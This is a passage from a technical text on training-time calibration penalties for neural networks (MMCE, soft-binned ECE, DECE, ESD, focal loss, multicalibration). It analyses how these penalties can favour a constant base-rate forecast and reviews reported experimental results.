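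ECE is awkward to use as a training penalty because its hard bins make it change abruptly, and gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, works best on a loss that changes smoothly. Most substitutes smooth the bins. They still give a score of zero to a forecaster who always reports the base rate, and the smoothing can extend that score to forecasters whose reports are only close to the base rate.

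### The steps in binned ECE

Gradient descent changes each weight of a network in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. For n answers, let r be the confidence in an answer, and let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Binned ECE is then

(1/n) × Σ over bins | Σ within the bin (c − r) |

Changing the weights can shift confidences within a bin, move an answer into another bin, or turn a wrong answer into a right one. Only the first effect has a usable slope. An answer changes bins only when its confidence crosses a bin edge, and a wrong answer becomes right only when the correct class becomes the top prediction. Bin membership and correctness are therefore step functions, with zero slope everywhere except at the steps, where the slope is undefined.

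The remaining slope is the same for right and wrong answers in a bin. If the bin's average confidence is above its accuracy, gradient descent lowers every confidence in it at the same rate. In a small batch, chance often determines whether confidences rise or fall. A batch of 128 answers in 15 bins averages fewer than nine answers per bin, and at 70% accuracy a perfectly calibrated bin of that size has a typical gap of about 0.13 between confidence and accuracy.

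Large batches reduce this problem. In *ESD*, Yoon, Tee and colleagues (2023) added ordinary binned ECE to log loss for a CIFAR-100 classifier. Test ECE fell from 22.4% to 14.6% with 512 images per batch, but only to 21.0% with 128. *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support* (2024) used binned ECE as the loss for fitting a recalibration map and found that this destabilized training without further regularization.

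### MMCE: comparing pairs of answers

Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain (2018), in *Trainable Calibration Measures for Neural Networks from Kernel Mean Embeddings*, replaced the bins with a comparison of every pair of answers in a batch. (Aviral Kumar, the lead author, is not the Kumar of the scaling-binning calibrator.) Their penalty is the maximum mean calibration error, or MMCE. For a batch of m answers,

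MMCE² = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (cᵢ − rᵢ)(cⱼ − rⱼ) k(rᵢ, rⱼ)

The kernel k measures how close two confidences are. Kumar and colleagues used the Laplacian kernel, k(r, r′) = exp(−|r − r′|/0.4), which is 1 for equal confidences and falls to 0.37 when they are 0.4 apart. Two errors at similar confidences raise the sum if they are in the same direction and lower it if they are in opposite directions. Errors can still cancel, as they do inside a bin, but the cancellation weakens gradually as the difference between their confidences grows.

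Each training step works as follows:

1. Run the network on a batch of about 100 cases and record each confidence and whether the answer was right.
2. Add up the products over all pairs, divide by m², and take the square root.
3. Multiply by λ and add log loss.
4. Compute the slope with respect to the weights, treating each c as a fixed number.

MMCE smooths the bins but leaves correctness as a step function, so it can adjust only confidence. Better answers have to come from log loss.

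A network gets fewer answers wrong on its training data than on new data, so few errors contribute to the plain penalty during training. Kumar and colleagues therefore define a weighted form as well. If n of the m answers are right, it replaces the factor 1/m with 1/n for each right answer and 1/(m − n) for each wrong one, which gives the two groups equal total weight. A wrong answer at 0.99 then pulls down the confidence of the many right answers near 1, whereas log loss keeps pushing those confidences up.

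### Zero for every calibrated forecaster

The population version of MMCE² is the expected value of (c − r)(c′ − r′)k(r, r′) for two answers drawn independently. If the forecaster is calibrated, then given the reports r and r′, the answers are right with probabilities r and r′, so c − r and c′ − r′ each have an expected value of zero. Because the draws are independent, the product of these differences also has an expected value of zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by k(r, r′), which is constant for given reports. This holds for every pair of reports, so MMCE is zero.

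The proof that MMCE is zero for a calibrated forecaster assumes only calibration, so it also applies to a forecaster who always reports the base rate. Kumar and colleagues also prove the converse, that MMCE is zero only for a calibrated forecaster, provided the kernel is flexible enough to approximate any continuous function of the report. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) calls this two-way property "faithfulness".

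Kumar and colleagues concluded from their theorem that MMCE is a proper scoring rule. That does not follow, because MMCE, like ECE, is computed over a whole set of reports and gives the base rate the same score as the true probabilities. They note that a model can reach an ECE of zero by always reporting the most common class's overall frequency, and they prove that, with this kernel, MMCE is never larger than ECE, so that model's MMCE is also zero.

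The theorem doesn't cover the weighted form. If a forecaster gives every answer the same confidence r, the right answers contribute 1 − r and the wrong ones −r, so weighted MMCE is |1 − 2r|. This is zero at r = 0.5, whatever the accuracy. In the running example, Forecaster B, who always reports 0.7, has a weighted MMCE of 0.40, and A, who reports the truth, has 0.28. The weighted penalty rewards underconfidence on the training data, which may offset overconfidence on new data, but how much underconfidence is needed depends on the network.

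### Between the base rate and the truth

Consider forecasters between B and A who report 0.7 + 0.2s for the easy questions and 0.7 − 0.2s for the hard ones. B has s = 0 and A has s = 1. The true frequencies are 0.9 and 0.5, so the gaps between frequency and report are 0.2(1 − s) and −0.2(1 − s). Each kind of question makes up half the total, and the two reports are 0.4s apart, so the kernel between them is e^(−s). Adding the four combinations of easy and hard gives

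MMCE² = ¼ × 0.04(1 − s)² × (1 + 1 − 2e^(−s))

= 0.02(1 − s)²(1 − e^(−s))

The factor (1 − s)² falls to zero at the truth, and 1 − e^(−s) falls to zero at the base rate.

| s | Reports (easy, hard) | Exact ECE | MMCE² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.72, 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.0015 |
| 0.3 | 0.76, 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.0020 |
| 0.8 | 0.86, 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
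| 1 | 0.90, 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Setting the slope to zero gives 2e^s + s = 3, so the peak is at s ≈ 0.30. Gradient descent on the two reports stays on this line because the easy and hard questions are symmetric around 0.7. If the reports start at 0.80 and 0.60, they reach the true probabilities. If they start at 0.75 and 0.65 (s = 0.25), they both end at the base rate, even though the forecaster could initially tell the easy questions from the hard ones.

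Exact ECE has no such peak. It equals 0.2(1 − s) whenever the two reports differ, so descent from any such pair would lead to the truth. The kernel turns ECE's isolated drop at the base rate into a slope leading down to it. A narrower kernel shortens the slope, and with a width of 0.04 the peak moves to about s = 0.16. But each answer then has fewer nearby answers to be compared with, so the estimate from one batch is noisier.

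The training loss contains MMCE rather than its square. Both peak in the same place, but close to the base rate MMCE is about 0.14√s, whose slope grows without limit as s approaches zero. The penalty therefore pulls the two reports toward the base rate most strongly just before they merge.

### The first MMCE experiments

Kumar and colleagues compared training on log loss alone with training on log loss plus weighted MMCE, choosing λ by cross-validation. They also applied temperature scaling to the networks trained on log loss alone. These are three of their eleven combinations of dataset and network:

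| Dataset and network | Method | ECE | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Log loss | 4.3% | 93.1% | 0.31 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.9% | 93.1% | 0.23 |
| | With MMCE | 1.2% | 93.4% | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | Log loss | 19.6% | 67.0% | 1.74 |
| | Temperature scaling | 2.5% | 67.0% | 1.26 |
| | With MMCE | 6.9% | 67.7% | 1.24 |
| 20 Newsgroups, convolutional network | Log loss | 16.5% | 74.2% | 1.34 |
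| | Temperature scaling | 15.8% | 74.2% | 1.02 |
| | With MMCE | 6.5% | 73.9% | 0.97 |

These networks did not collapse to predicting the base rate. Adding MMCE lowered test log loss in all nine combinations for which the paper reports it. With a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, 72% of predictions still had confidence above 0.99, and 99.7% of those were right. Temperature scaling left only 40% of predictions above 0.99, with similar accuracy.

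Most of the improvement in ECE came from the weighting. The plain form, which the theorem covers, lowered ECE for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 from 4.3% to 3.2%, and the weighted form lowered it to 1.2%. With the plain form, ECE on 20 Newsgroups was still 15.8%.

*Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) extended the kernel approach to the full list of class probabilities and showed that MMCE is a special case of the resulting kernel error. *Calibration by Distribution Matching* (Marx, Zalouk and Ermon, 2023) developed trainable kernel measures for both classification and regression.

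### Soft-binned ECE

Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (2021), kept the bins but let each answer belong partly to several of them. If bin j has its center at ξⱼ, an answer with confidence r belongs to it with weight

uⱼ(r) = exp(−(r − ξⱼ)²/T) / Σₗ exp(−(r − ξₗ)²/T)

This is a softmax, so each answer's weights add up to 1. The temperature T controls how widely those weights spread across the bins. As T approaches zero, the weights approach those of ordinary hard binning.

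The size Sⱼ of a bin is the sum of its weights, and its confidence Cⱼ and accuracy Aⱼ are weighted averages. Soft-binned ECE, or SB-ECE, is then

( Σⱼ (Sⱼ/n) |Aⱼ − Cⱼ|^p )^(1/p)

with p = 1 for absolute gaps and p = 2 for the root of the average squared gap. For training, Karandikar and colleagues used a second version, which compares the bin's accuracy with each answer's own confidence:

( (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ uⱼ(rᵢ) |Aⱼ − rᵢ|^p )^(1/p)

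Both versions are zero for Forecaster B, who always reports the base rate, because the accuracy in every bin equals that report. The second version is not zero for Forecaster A, who reports the true probabilities. In the running example, with 15 bins, T = 0.01 and p = 2, A's penalty is about 0.018, because the bins between 0.5 and 0.9 contain a little of both kinds of question and their accuracy matches neither report. So even with unlimited data, B gets a lower penalty than A.

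In the main experiments, Karandikar and colleagues measured ECE with p = 2 and equal numbers of cases per bin, and accepted a drop in accuracy of up to 1%. For a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, log loss alone gave an accuracy of 78.7% and an ECE of 9.1%, which temperature scaling lowered to 5.4%. Their best result with SB-ECE was an accuracy of 78.6% and an ECE of 2.3%, but it used focal loss, a variant of log loss that gives less weight to cases the network already gets right with high confidence. Focal loss alone gave an ECE of 4.7%. On ImageNet, where they kept log loss, SB-ECE lowered ECE from 3.8% to 3.1% and accuracy from 75.8% to 74.7%. They did not report log loss on the test data, so we can't tell from these results how much information the confidences kept.

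The same measure can be used to fit a recalibration map after training. Karandikar and colleagues used it to choose the temperature in temperature scaling. The margin-aware map of Guo, Tao and colleagues, described earlier, also uses 15 soft bins, and it smooths the absolute value as well.

### DECE: tuning on held-out data

Bohdal, Yang and Hospedales (2021), in *Meta-Calibration*, also smoothed the remaining step function, correctness. Their differentiable ECE, or DECE, starts from the rank of the true class among the network's logits, which is 1 plus the number of classes with a higher logit. It replaces each yes-or-no comparison with a steep S-shaped curve:

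R = 1 + Σ σ(a(zⱼ − z))

Here z is the logit of the true class, the sum runs over the other classes, and a is large (100 in the paper's experiments). The soft correctness is max(0, 2 − R), which is close to 1 when the true class ranks first and close to 0 when it ranks second or lower.

DECE also has its own soft bins, with weights softmax((w·r + b)/τ). *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) gives w as the list 1, 2, …, M. If b subtracts from each bin's score the sum of the edges below that bin, each bin's score exceeds the previous bin's exactly when r rises above the edge between them. SB-ECE instead uses distance from the bin's center, a method that Bohdal and colleagues found can be very inaccurate in the first and last bins. Lane also judges DECE to be the closer approximation to ECE.

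Bohdal and colleagues doubted that adding DECE to the training loss would help, because networks are usually well calibrated on the data they have already learned. They used it to tune label smoothing instead. Label smoothing trains the network toward a probability slightly below 1 for the correct class and shares the remainder among all the classes. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw one batch of training cases and one batch of held-out cases.
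2. Update the network to reduce log loss on the smoothed training labels.
3. Compute DECE for the updated network on the held-out batch.
4. Work out how the smoothing amounts affected that DECE through the update, and adjust them to lower it.

They compared this with several alternatives for a ResNet-18, giving each class its own smoothing amount:

| Training loss | Held-out target for smoothing | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 ECE |
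|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | None | 5.0% | 4.2% | 22.9% | 8.8% |
| Log loss + DECE | None | 10.2% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 4.4% |
| Log loss | Log loss | 5.2% | 1.5% | 24.3% | 4.7% |
| Log loss | MMCE | 5.3% | 37.7% | 23.9% | 26.1% |
| Log loss | DECE | 5.2% | 1.4% | 24.0% | 3.4% |

Adding DECE directly to the loss doubled the error rate on CIFAR-10. Tuning with DECE on held-out data avoided this and gave the lowest ECE, but tuning with log loss on the held-out data did nearly as well on CIFAR-10. Much of the benefit therefore came from tuning on held-out data, which also works with a proper score such as log loss.

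MMCE failed badly as a target. If those networks were underconfident throughout, their average confidence was about 57% on CIFAR-10 and 50% on CIFAR-100. Both averages are close to the 50% that the weighted form favors, which may explain the failure.

Bohdal and colleagues did not report log loss on the test data. Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with their method took more than three times as long as ordinary training.

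### ESD: no bins and no kernel

MMCE needs a kernel width, and SB-ECE needs a number of bins and a temperature. Yoon and colleagues found that the results were sensitive to these settings, and proposed a penalty without them, the expected squared difference (ESD). For a threshold α, let

d(α) = expected value of (c − r), counting only answers with r ≤ α and treating the rest as zero

A calibrated forecaster has d(α) = 0 at every threshold. ESD is the average of d(α)² with α drawn from the forecaster's own reports.

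Estimating d from a batch and squaring it would overstate ESD, because the square of a noisy estimate is too large on average. For each answer i in a batch of N, ESD therefore takes the N − 1 other answers, assigns each the value c − r if its confidence is at most rᵢ and 0 otherwise, and computes their mean ḡᵢ and variance Sᵢ². The estimate is

ESD = (1/N) Σᵢ [ ḡᵢ² − Sᵢ²/(N − 1) ]

The subtracted term removes the overstatement. The threshold is still a step function, but c − r has a slope on either side of it, which is enough for training.

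In the running example, ESD is 0.005(1 − s)² for every s above 0, and zero at s = 0. It has the same shape as the square of exact ECE, so unlike MMCE, it has no slope leading down to the base rate. A forecaster who already reports the base rate still gets a perfect score.

Yoon and colleagues compared ESD with plain MMCE and SB-ECE on six datasets. They used Karandikar and colleagues' interleaved training, applying log loss to 90% of the training data and the penalty to the other 10%. ESD had the lowest ECE on all six datasets. For a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, ESD lowered ECE from 23.8% to 13.6% and accuracy from 68.4% to 67.4%. MMCE gave 13.9% ECE and 66.5% accuracy, and SB-ECE gave 14.7% ECE and 67.3% accuracy. On SNLI, where a language model judges whether one sentence follows from another, ESD lowered ECE from 4.2% to 1.0% and accuracy from 90.2% to 89.3%.

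Each penalty's settings were chosen to give the lowest ECE on validation data while losing less than 1.5% in accuracy. This rule would not reject a network that had come to assign every prediction a confidence equal to its average accuracy, and the paper reports no log loss that could rule out this outcome.

### Later comparisons

MMCE has had the most retesting. Four papers trained networks on CIFAR-10 with log loss, then with MMCE added:

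| Paper | Network | ECE without → with MMCE | Accuracy without → with MMCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 4.3% → 1.2% | 93.1% → 93.4% |
| Bohdal and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 4.2% → 4.5% | 95.1% → 94.9% |
| Karandikar and colleagues | Wide ResNet | 5.6% → 1.6% | 95.5% → 95.0% |
| Yoon and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 5.5% → 4.9% | 92.9% → 91.5% |

The rows are not exact repetitions because the setups differ. Bohdal and colleagues used the weighted form with λ fixed at 2, Yoon and colleagues used the plain form with interleaved training, and Karandikar and colleagues measured ECE with squared gaps. The penalty cut ECE by more than two thirds in two papers and barely changed it in the other two, so its effect depends heavily on its settings. None of the three later papers reproduced the small accuracy gain reported in the original.

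Temperature scaling removes much of the advantage. In Yoon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, it lowered the ECE of the network trained on log loss alone to 1.9%, compared with 1.6% for the network trained with ESD. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) trained networks with log loss, focal loss and MMCE and found almost no correlation between their ECE before and after temperature scaling. ECE at the end of training is therefore a poor guide to which network will be better calibrated after recalibration.

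In *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, Horowitz and Gal (October 2026) compared seven training methods, including MMCE and two other calibration penalties, and chose each method's hyperparameters by log loss on validation data. They avoided choosing by ECE because too strong a penalty can lower ECE while worsening accuracy and log loss. They also tested a new penalty of their own, which encourages a network to give similar predictions to similar cases. After temperature scaling, this penalty had the lowest log loss in seven of eight image and tabular settings, although its ECE before scaling was less competitive. A network that gave every case the same prediction would also satisfy the penalty, so they kept log loss as the main training objective.

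## Why calibration penalties are trained together with log loss

The networks in the previous section were trained on log loss, or a close relative of it, plus a calibration penalty. The usual argument for this combination assumes unlimited data and a network that can report any probability. Under those assumptions, adding the penalty is safe but unnecessary. The penalty can help only when the data or the network is limited, and then the combination is no longer guaranteed to be safe.

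### Truth as the only global minimum

Expected log loss is lowest only when a model reports the true probabilities, a standard result that Guo and colleagues cite. True probabilities are also calibrated, so a penalty such as MMCE or ESD is zero there and cannot be lower anywhere else. Any other set of reports has a higher log loss and a penalty at least as large. So for every λ from zero upward,

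log loss + λ × penalty

has its lowest value at the truth and nowhere else. In the running example, A's total is 0.509 and B's is 0.611, whatever the value of λ. The penalty alone would give both forecasters zero, and log loss breaks the tie.

This argument holds for any penalty that is never negative and is zero at the truth. Some penalties in use are not zero at the truth. As described earlier, A's weighted MMCE is 0.28. The version of soft-binned ECE that Karandikar and colleagues used for training is about 0.018 for A and zero for B. At λ = 6, this penalty brings A's total to 0.617, worse than B's 0.611.

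### Local minima and the size of λ

Depending on where it starts, gradient descent can stop at a local minimum. The forecasters between B and A report 0.7 + 0.2s for the easy questions and 0.7 − 0.2s for the hard ones. At s = 0, log loss falls by 0.04/0.21, or about 0.19, per unit of s, while squared MMCE rises by 0.02. If λ is above about 9.5, the penalty rises faster than log loss falls. Any small change to the two reports then increases the total, so the base rate is a local minimum.

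Kumar and colleagues used unsquared MMCE, whose slope at the base rate is infinite, so the base rate is a local minimum for every positive λ. Its basin is small when λ is small. At λ = 0.1, the basin covers only reports within about 0.0003 of 0.7.

The table shows where the total peaks on the line between B and A. Reports that start closer together than the reports at the peak move to the base rate, and reports that start further apart move toward the truth.

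| λ | Peak with squared MMCE | Peak with MMCE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.716, 0.684 |
| 10 | 0.702, 0.698 | 0.753, 0.647 |
| 100 | 0.753, 0.647 | 0.759, 0.641 |

Kumar and colleagues trained their networks with the penalty from scratch (adding it to an already trained network helped less). These networks did not end up in the basin, even though an untrained network gives nearly the same report for every case and so might be expected to start there. One likely reason is that log loss can fall much further early in training than in this example. A network that guesses evenly among 100 classes has a log loss of 4.6, while MMCE cannot exceed 1.

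The same λ can be weak for one penalty and strong for another. On the line between B and A, squared MMCE never exceeds 0.0025, while exact ECE reaches almost 0.2. So developers have to choose λ by experiment. Validation log loss is a safer guide than validation ECE, because a network that has collapsed to the base rate can still have a low ECE.

### Small batches

Gradient descent minimizes the average penalty over small batches, which can differ from the penalty on the whole population. Chance differences are larger in small batches, and they add more to the ECE of a forecaster who uses more distinct reports. Over batches of 100 questions from the running example, A's average ECE is about 0.045 and B's is about 0.037. If λ is above about 12, B has the lower average total, so truthful reporting is no longer the global minimum.

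The threshold is lower when the true probabilities vary more. Suppose they are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the penalty is ECE with 15 bins on batches of 128. A truthful forecaster's penalty averages about 0.11, compared with 0.035 for a forecaster who always reports 0.5. The truthful forecaster's log loss is lower by 0.19, so the constant forecaster has the lower total once the penalty's weight, λ, exceeds about 2.7. Yoon and colleagues searched values of λ from 0.2 to 10 for the penalties they compared, including soft-binned ECE.

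Gruber and Buettner show that, as the number of cases shrinks, this overstatement grows fastest for models with low true ECE. The penalty is therefore most misleading for models that are already well calibrated.

Squared MMCE does not have this bias toward constant reports. Its sum pairs each answer with itself as well as with the others, and in a batch of m answers these self-pairs add 1/m of the Brier score. When m = 100, they add 0.0017 for A and 0.0021 for B, which slightly favors A's truthful reports. Unsquared MMCE is almost the same for both forecasters, at about 0.036 for A and 0.037 for B. ESD subtracts an estimate of the chance variation, so on average it favors neither.

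### When the model cannot report the truth

The argument for the pairing also assumes that the model can report the true probabilities. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example where it can't. Each case has one measurement, x, which is spread evenly from −3 to 1 when the event doesn't happen and from −1 to 3 when it does. The two outcomes are equally common, so the true probability of the event is 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1.

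Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these three steps. The curve with the lowest log loss is about σ(1.45x), which rises from 0.19 to 0.81 across the middle range, where the true probability is 0.5 throughout. Its log loss is 0.424 and its ECE is about 0.12. Logistic regression can also predict a constant 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated but has a log loss of 0.693.

With exact ECE added as a penalty weighted by λ, the curve's total loss is 0.424 + 0.12λ, and adjusting its steepness hardly lowers the ECE. The constant's total loss is 0.693 for every λ. Once λ exceeds about 2.3, the constant is the global minimum, so training with the penalty would discard all the information x gives about the outcome.

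A recalibration map would do much better. The curve gives a different report for every x, so a map can turn reports below 0.19 into 0, reports above 0.81 into 1, and the rest into 0.5. These are the true probabilities, and their log loss is 0.347.

### Overfitting to log loss

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* gives two reasons why a model trained with a proper loss can still be poorly calibrated. The model may not fit the problem, as in the logistic example, or it may overfit. Researchers added calibration penalties to neural network training mainly because of overfitting.

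Training on log loss can make a network overconfident because a training set usually contains only one outcome for each case. If an event had a 50% chance and happened, a prediction of 1 gives the lowest training loss for that case. A network flexible enough to memorize the training set can approach 1 or 0 on every case.

In the training run described earlier, where log loss on the test images worsened as accuracy improved, Guo and colleagues cut the learning rate by a factor of ten after 250 passes through the training data. Test error and log loss both dropped immediately, but log loss then rose during the rest of training.

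### When a proper loss is enough

Błasiok and colleagues asked when minimizing a proper loss calibrates a model without a calibration penalty. They start from the result that, under any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its reports would lower its expected loss. If cases with report r come true at a different rate f, replacing r with f lowers the loss, but no replacement lowers it once every report matches its rate.

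Neural networks cannot easily represent every such function, so the main theorem considers only gentle adjustments. An adjustment adds η(r) to each report r, where η changes by no more than r does. Let G be the largest reduction in Brier score that such an adjustment can achieve. Let S be the smooth calibration error, which is the largest possible average of (y − r)η(r) over functions η that are equally gentle and stay between −1 and 1. Then

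S² ≤ G ≤ 2S

Forecaster C reports 0.95 and 0.60 when the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, so the best adjustment subtracts 0.05 from the first report and 0.10 from the second. This gives G = 0.00625 and S = 0.075, so S² is about 0.0056, just under G. Błasiok and colleagues prove a similar result for log loss, with the adjustment applied to the log-odds.

So if no gentle adjustment to a trained model's predictions would lower its loss, the model must be nearly calibrated, even if its loss is far from the lowest possible. B also meets this condition, because no function of its constant report can lower its loss. The theorem guarantees calibration but not resolution, which has to come from the rest of the training on log loss.

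Whether a model meets the condition depends partly on what it can represent. A decision tree can change the probability at each of its leaves, so it can make any adjustment to its own reports. A deep network can make gentle adjustments with a few extra layers. Logistic regression fails in the example above because it cannot make them. Błasiok and colleagues also consider training that minimizes the Brier score plus λ times a measure of the model's complexity. If the model class allows these adjustments and each one adds at most 1 to the complexity, the smooth calibration error is at most √λ.

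The theorem concerns loss on the population, while training lowers loss on the training set. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why the image classifiers of 2017 were overconfident and many later networks were not. The earlier networks fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new cases. Later models trained on so much data, in some cases using each example about once, that the two losses were nearly the same. This explanation is informal, since nobody has proved that ordinary training removes every helpful adjustment.

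During training, log loss can still fall while calibration gets worse, as in the margin-aware recalibration experiment described earlier. Guo, Tao and colleagues prove that changing the temperature on some of the cases can have this effect. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only once no helpful adjustment remains.

### Little left to correct on the training data

A penalty computed on the training set may not prevent overfitting. Once a network gets every training case right with confidence near 1, every gap c − r is close to zero, and so is any penalty built from those gaps. When Yoon and colleagues trained a network with log loss alone, ECE approached zero on the training data but rose on the test data.

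If every training answer is right, MMCE falls as confidences move toward 1, so the remaining penalty can add to log loss's push toward overconfidence. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that MMCE cannot prevent overfitting in this situation. The weighted form doesn't help either, because it gives extra weight to wrong answers and there are none.

The model still makes mistakes on held-out cases, so a calibration penalty computed on those cases can detect overconfidence. This is the reason for the interleaved training described earlier, although it leaves fewer cases for training with log loss.

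The penalty can also overfit the data used for fitting. *h-calibration* (2025) replaced log loss with binned ECE when fitting a flexible recalibration map for two CIFAR-10 networks. For one network, ECE fell on the fitting data but not on the test set. For the other, it stayed high on both, possibly because hard bins provide little useful gradient.

A different proper score may also be enough. When Bohdal and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 on the Brier score alone, its ECE was 1.2%. Log loss with weighted MMCE gave 4.4%, no better than log loss alone, and their own held-out tuning did slightly worse than the Brier score. The Brier score probably helped because it rewards extreme confidence so little. Raising the reported probability of a correct prediction from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers log loss by 0.009 but the Brier score by only 0.0001.

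### Focal loss

Focal loss gives up propriety in order to reduce overconfidence. If r is the probability a network gives to the correct class, the loss is

−(1 − r)^γ ln r

With γ = 0 this is log loss. A larger γ shrinks the loss on cases where r is already high, so pushing r toward 1 reduces the loss by less.

Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, prove that focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above zero. With two classes and γ = 3, a forecaster who believes a class has probability 0.9 minimizes expected loss by reporting about 0.65, though a forecaster who believes 0.5 should still report 0.5. When expected loss is minimized, a highest reported probability between 0.5 and 1 is always too low. With many classes, reports well below 0.5 can be too high instead.

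This distortion does much less damage than collapsing to the base rate. The most likely class still gets the highest reported probability, and Charoenphakdee and colleagues give a formula that recovers the true probabilities from the reports, so no information is lost. In practice, the underconfidence that focal loss encourages can offset the overconfidence from overfitting, although the two may differ in size.

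In their CIFAR-100 experiments, Karandikar and colleagues added the calibration penalty, soft-binned ECE, to focal loss instead of log loss. Focal loss alone gave a lower ECE than log loss, but it overcorrected and left the network underconfident. Applying temperature scaling to this network raised its ECE from 4.7% to 6.5%, whereas adding soft-binned ECE during training lowered it. A penalty has a clearer purpose with focal loss than with log loss, because minimizing focal loss gives the wrong probabilities even with unlimited data. But the true probabilities are no longer guaranteed to minimize the combined loss, since they do not minimize focal loss.

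### Refine, then calibrate

A network need not be calibrated when training stops if a recalibration map can repair its calibration afterward. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method on this idea. It splits a proper loss into calibration error, which the best remapping of the predictions would remove, and refinement error, which would remain.

When they tracked both errors for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two reached their lowest points at different times. The network became overconfident while its ability to tell the classes apart was still improving. Developers often keep the version of a network with the lowest validation loss, a practice called early stopping. That version is a compromise, with neither error at its minimum. Berta and colleagues propose these steps instead:

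1. Train the network on log loss as usual.
2. After each epoch, fit a temperature on the validation set and record the validation loss after scaling.
3. Keep the version of the network for which this scaled loss is lowest.
4. Apply temperature scaling to that version.

The chosen version may have a worse loss before scaling than an earlier one, because the last step will remove most of its overconfidence. A network that gave the same report for every case would do badly in step 3, since no temperature can make it informative. The method therefore needs no calibration penalty or λ.

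Berta and colleagues trained two kinds of network on three image datasets, ten times each. Their rule gave a lower test log loss than ordinary early stopping followed by temperature scaling, and did so more consistently than stopping at the best validation accuracy. It also helped on most of the 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 cases, but the results on smaller datasets were noisy. They also analyzed logistic regression on two overlapping bell-shaped groups. The amount of regularization that minimized calibration error differed from the amount that minimized refinement error, so the conflict is not limited to deep networks.

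The method relies on temperature scaling to correct any remaining miscalibration. A single temperature corrects it exactly in the logistic regression analysis, but could not do so for Forecaster C. For other kinds of model, Berta and colleagues suggest a different map, such as isotonic regression for yes-or-no predictions.

A temperature fitted on one kind of data may also be wrong for another. Karandikar and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. Networks trained with focal loss or a calibration penalty had a lower ECE on these images than networks trained on log loss and then temperature-scaled. This is the best evidence for addressing calibration during training, but the comparison reports only ECE and error rates. A network could have done well on both by moving its confidences closer to its average accuracy.

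## Stronger calibration conditions, from 2017: tests a constant forecast fails

A forecaster who always reports the base rate is calibrated, so calibration penalties and recalibration maps need a proper score beside them. Another response is to make the calibration condition stricter. Forecaster B, who reports 0.7 for all 1,000 questions in the running example, is calibrated over the whole set. But 90% of the answers to easy questions are right and only 50% of the answers to hard ones, so B fails any test that checks the two groups separately.

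### Calibration in every group

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) turned this idea into a condition called multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. Their concern was fairness. Suppose most members of a community are unlikely to repay a loan, and a lender assigns every member the same low probability of repaying. The forecasts can be calibrated for the community as a whole, but the members who would repay can't get loans.

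To apply the condition, an evaluator lists a collection of groups, which may overlap. A forecaster is multicalibrated if, for every group S on the list and every report r,

P(Y = 1 | R = r, case in S) = r

The working definition allows a tolerance α within each group. Among cases given the same report, the average true probability may differ from that report by up to α, and a fraction α of the group may be exempt. If the groups are "easy" and "hard", B's calibration error is 0.2 in each group and A's is zero in both. Any rule that a computer can apply to a case's features can define a group, so groups aren't limited to categories such as race or sex.

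The algorithm for reaching multicalibration repeats one kind of correction:

1. Start with any forecaster, such as one that reports 0.5 for every case.
2. Divide the scale of reports into narrow levels. For each group and level with enough cases, compare the average report with the frequency of the event.
3. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, shift all the reports in that group and level by the gap.
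4. Repeat until no such gap remains, then give all the cases in each level their average report.

Starting from B, one correction raises the easy questions to 0.9 and another lowers the hard ones to 0.5, which turns B into A.

The algorithm eventually stops, even though correcting one group can disturb another that overlaps it, because every correction lowers the squared error. If a correction removes a gap g from a share w of the cases, the expected Brier score falls by wg². B's two corrections each lower it by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, together taking it from 0.21 to 0.17. If the algorithm only makes corrections that affect at least 1% of cases and remove a gap of at least 0.1, each one lowers the score by at least 0.0001. If it starts by reporting 0.5 for every case, the average squared distance from the truth is at most 0.25, so it can make at most 2,500 corrections.

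For the same reason, an existing model can be multicalibrated with little loss of accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the squared error need not rise by more than 6α. It can also fall substantially, because the corrections use group membership as well as the model's forecast and so can separate cases that the model had given the same forecast.

### When the groups leave only the truth

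If the list has a group for every combination of features, a forecast passes only if each report equals the true probability given those features. Reporting the true probabilities is likewise the only way to get the best expected score under a strictly proper scoring rule. But the evaluator would need many outcomes for every combination, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that a small sample cannot provide them.

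A shorter list can be enough. *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (2023) proves that multicalibration with respect to a class of functions forces the best possible forecast if and only if the class satisfies a "weak learning" condition. Roughly, the condition requires that whenever a constant forecast misses predictable variation within a set of cases, at least one function in the class captures part of it.

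### One forecast for many decisions

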